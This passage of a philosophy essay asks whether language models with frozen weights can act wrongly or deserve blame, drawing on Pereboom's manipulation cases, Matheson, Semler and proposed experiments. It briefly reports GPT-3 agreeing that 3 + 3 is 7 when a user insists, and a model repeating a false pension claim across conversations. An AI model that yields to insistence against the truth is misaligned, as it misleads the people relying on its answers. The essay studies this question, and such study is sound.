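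Fleig-Goldstein would test language models in this way without changing their weights, which he compares to testing an adult's commitments without altering her genes or her childhood. He treats a misleading message as a test of commitment because it makes the task harder, just as hunger tests a vegan's commitment. GPT-3 would agree that 3 + 3 was 7 if a user insisted, while GPT-4 held to 6, which he takes as evidence of a real but limited commitment to rational norms. By contrast, some image generators put an elephant in a picture of "a room with no elephant", apologised when the user complained, and drew another elephant. He says newer ones handle this case better but make similar mistakes elsewhere.

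Fleig-Goldstein's account of commitment is broad. He accepts that a toaster that fetched bread from the cupboard and ordered more when it ran out would be committed to making toast. He also accepts that someone who recycles only to win people's trust before deceiving them has a commitment to recycling. So a commitment in his sense shows how firmly a system pursues something, but not why. The account answers the worry that a model will give up a norm under pressure, but Semler would still want to know whether the model holds to the norm for a moral reason.

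### Manipulation

Even a firm commitment to the right norms, held for moral reasons, might not belong to the model in the way that blame requires, because its makers put it there. The best-known version of this objection is Derk Pereboom's sequence of cases. In each case, Professor Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons. Plum often but not always reasons selfishly, he can regulate his behaviour by moral reasons, and no irresistible desire drives him. He therefore passes the usual compatibilist tests in every case, and the cases differ only in the source of his reasoning.

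| Case | Source of Plum's selfish reasoning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists control his thinking from moment to moment |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life |
| 3 | His household and community trained him when he was too young to resist |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world, including a normal upbringing |

Most people hesitate to blame Plum when neuroscientists have shaped his character. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make Plum responsible, so he is not responsible in the last case either. If this is right, nobody deserves blame in a deterministic world. A developer who trains a model to have certain values seems to have at least as much control over it as the neuroscientists who programmed Plum had over him.

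*Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Machines* (Matheson, 2012) responds to the case in which neuroscientists programme Plum at the start of his life by distinguishing two kinds of programming. Under strong programming, a device stops Bert whenever he is about to have an unselfish thought. Under weak programming, the programmers arrange Cathy's brain early in life so that she is likely to grow up selfish, but she takes part in her own development and could still change if she met someone kind. Matheson thinks manipulation removes responsibility only when it overrides something in the agent's character, as it does with Bert. Weak programming gives Cathy her initial character, so there is nothing yet for it to override. He concludes that androids that resembled people in everything but origin could be responsible too.

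Matheson suggests that people excuse Cathy because they secretly believe that the programming overrides her soul. This is not very convincing, because someone who has never believed in souls may still think it unfair to punish Cathy for turning out exactly as somebody else planned. The distinction between strong and weak programming is useful even without this explanation. If a developer adds a filter that replaces every answer about locks with a refusal, the filter overrides the model as the device overrides Bert. Training the model to consider who owns the lock is closer to what the programmers did to Cathy.

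Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä reach the opposite conclusion about machines. In a 2019 article on robots and responsibility, they argue that even a robot with all the capacities that moral agency requires would not be responsible, because its engineered history would deprive it of autonomy. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that whether people govern themselves depends partly on how they acquired their values. On his view, if someone implants a value in a person by bypassing her judgement, and she cannot give that value up, the actions it leads to are not her own.

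### Upbringing

The obvious reply is that parents instil values too. Small children do not choose whether to learn honesty, and they learn much of it before they can judge its worth. Rosas similarly argues that getting its goals from outside need not deprive a machine of freedom, since nobody chooses the range of possibilities they start with.

Mele's idea of bypassing helps show how far training resembles upbringing. When pretraining begins, a model is like a newborn in having no powers of judgement to bypass. By the time of preference alignment, it can already discuss whether a value is a good one, but training changes its weights regardless of what it would have said about the change. That is more like brainwashing a teenager than raising a baby. Upbringing also differs from training in that friends, teachers and books influence children too, and children can argue with their parents.

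The most important difference, though, is that people can later revise the values they were taught. A man who grew up among bigots may spend years getting rid of what they taught him. People usually blame him less at 18 than at 40, because by 40 he has had time to reconsider. If this is why they blame adults despite their upbringing, blame depends on the ability to revise values, not on where the values came from. An engineered system could have that ability, which counts against Hakli and Mäkelä's conclusion as a general claim about machines. A frozen model has it at most for the length of a conversation.

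Anyone who blames adults for acting on the values their parents gave them cannot consistently exempt a model from blame merely because its values came from someone else. This comparison does not refute Pereboom, because strict childhood training is one of his own cases and he thinks it excuses people too.

### What freezing adds

Suppose a model wrongly tells a customer that her pension has no exit fee, and she corrects it. The model may admit the mistake, explain what it overlooked and check the fees on her other pension without being asked. This is much what she would want from a person. But the correction doesn't carry over to new conversations, so the model tells the next customer the same thing.

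Frozen weights alone do not make this inevitable. If the service supplied a stored note about exit fees at the start of every conversation, the model's behaviour would change lastingly, much as a notebook may help a man who cannot form new memories to keep his promises. Whether the model itself has learned anything depends on the level at which we describe the system, as it did with the beads in Menace.

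How much this matters depends on what blame is for. If blame is about what a wrongdoer deserves for a past act, it depends mainly on what the agent understood at the time, what reasons it could respond to and whether it had control. What it can remember afterwards matters much less. A swindler who loses his memory in a car crash the next day still deserves as much blame for the swindle, although punishing him may have become pointless. Frozen weights therefore do not prevent a model from deserving blame, if it otherwise could. It may still be hard to identify what to blame, because if Chalmers is right that the agent is a thread, the next customer is talking to a different agent.

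If the purpose of blame is reform, it matters a great deal that the weights are frozen, because any lasting improvement depends on whoever controls the weights or the notes. Pereboom holds that nobody deserves blame, but he accepts forms of it that protect people or help wrongdoers improve. On that view, it makes sense to criticise a frozen model during a conversation if it responds to the criticism, and to take every further complaint to the developer.

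Fleig-Goldstein's account of failure is also forward-looking. A driver who misses a sign because another car is passing her dangerously has an excuse. If she misses it because she is upset about work, she deserves a ticket. If she repeatedly drives drunk, she should lose her licence. He bases these distinctions mainly on whether the driver could reasonably have improved. He thinks a system that cannot improve enough has shown itself incompetent, and that people should exclude it from the task rather than punish it on the grounds that it deserves to suffer.

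This standard is awkward to apply to a frozen model that makes the same pension mistake in a thousand threads and gives a convincing, perhaps sincere, apology in each. Each thread corrects its own error, but the model as a whole has a record like that of a driver with a thousand offences. A pension company has good reason to stop using the model because of that record, without deciding whether any single thread was to blame.

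### Acting wrongly and acting responsibly

Semler's thesis distinguishes deontic moral agents, who can do something morally wrong, from responsible moral agents, who can also deserve blame for it. If someone coerces Kanav into stealing a colleague's dog, the theft is wrong although Kanav is not responsible for it. Semler thinks some agents are permanently in this position. Lennie, in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, has a serious cognitive impairment and kills without meaning to. He knows to some extent that he has done wrong, but he is not fully answerable for it. A child who punches a classmate has also acted wrongly. Semler denies that people say so only to educate the child, since they would say the same of a child they will never meet.

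| Capacity | Acting wrongly | Acting responsibly | Do fixed weights rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action that comes from mental states | Required | Required | No, but Semler denies that current systems have mental states |
| Moral concepts | Required | Required | No, because a frozen model can apply a concept to new cases |
| Responsiveness to moral reasons | Not required | Required | No, because different reasons can lead to different replies |
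| Moral understanding | Not required | Required | No, but the model keeps no new insight after the conversation |

A frozen model might therefore meet the conditions for acting wrongly if it has beliefs and moral concepts. Acting responsibly is much harder, because the model would also have to recognise a moral reason as a reason and understand why it counts. Semler believes existing systems meet neither standard. Most of her evidence about reasoning comes from models from 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to what later models understand. Her argument that such systems have no mental states depends less on test results.

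The distinction also affects whether anyone is to blame. Semler says that a giraffe that carries off a bank's money has done nothing wrong, but the manager who put it in charge of security has. If language models are like the giraffe, only the people who build and use them can do wrong. If they are more like Lennie, a model could do something wrong for which nobody is fully responsible, even after a court has established what its makers should have done.

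### How to decide whether a frozen model can deserve blame

Experiments could settle part of the dispute. With the weights fixed, testers would give the model a request it refuses, such as one for help opening a neighbour's lock. They would then offer a good reason to help, such as a child in danger behind the door, and compare its effect with that of a bad argument, repeated insistence and a promise of high ratings. A model that changed its answer only for the good reason, across many unfamiliar subjects, would be responding to reasons in roughly the way Fischer and Ravizza require. Testers could also correct one of the model's mistakes and see whether it avoided a related mistake later in the conversation, then repeat the test with stored notes to see how much of the correction lasted.

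To answer Semler's worry about approval, researchers could alter the model's internal patterns, as in the proposed test for a representation of ownership. They would first weaken the pattern that represents the user's likely approval, and then the one that represents harm to the neighbour. If the refusals depended only on the representation of harm, it would be hard to argue that the model was like the man who kept his joke to himself. This result would not settle whether the model's representations were beliefs. Semler denies that they are, while List thinks people can judge this by how well beliefs explain what the system does.

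Philosophers have to decide by argument whether someone deserves blame for acting on values that other people installed, because no experiment can show it. Whatever they decide will apply to people as well as models. Those who agree with Pereboom will say that neither a frozen model nor a human being deserves blame. Others blame adults because adults have had years to reconsider their upbringing. They have a reason to excuse a frozen model, because it cannot carry its second thoughts from one conversation to the next.
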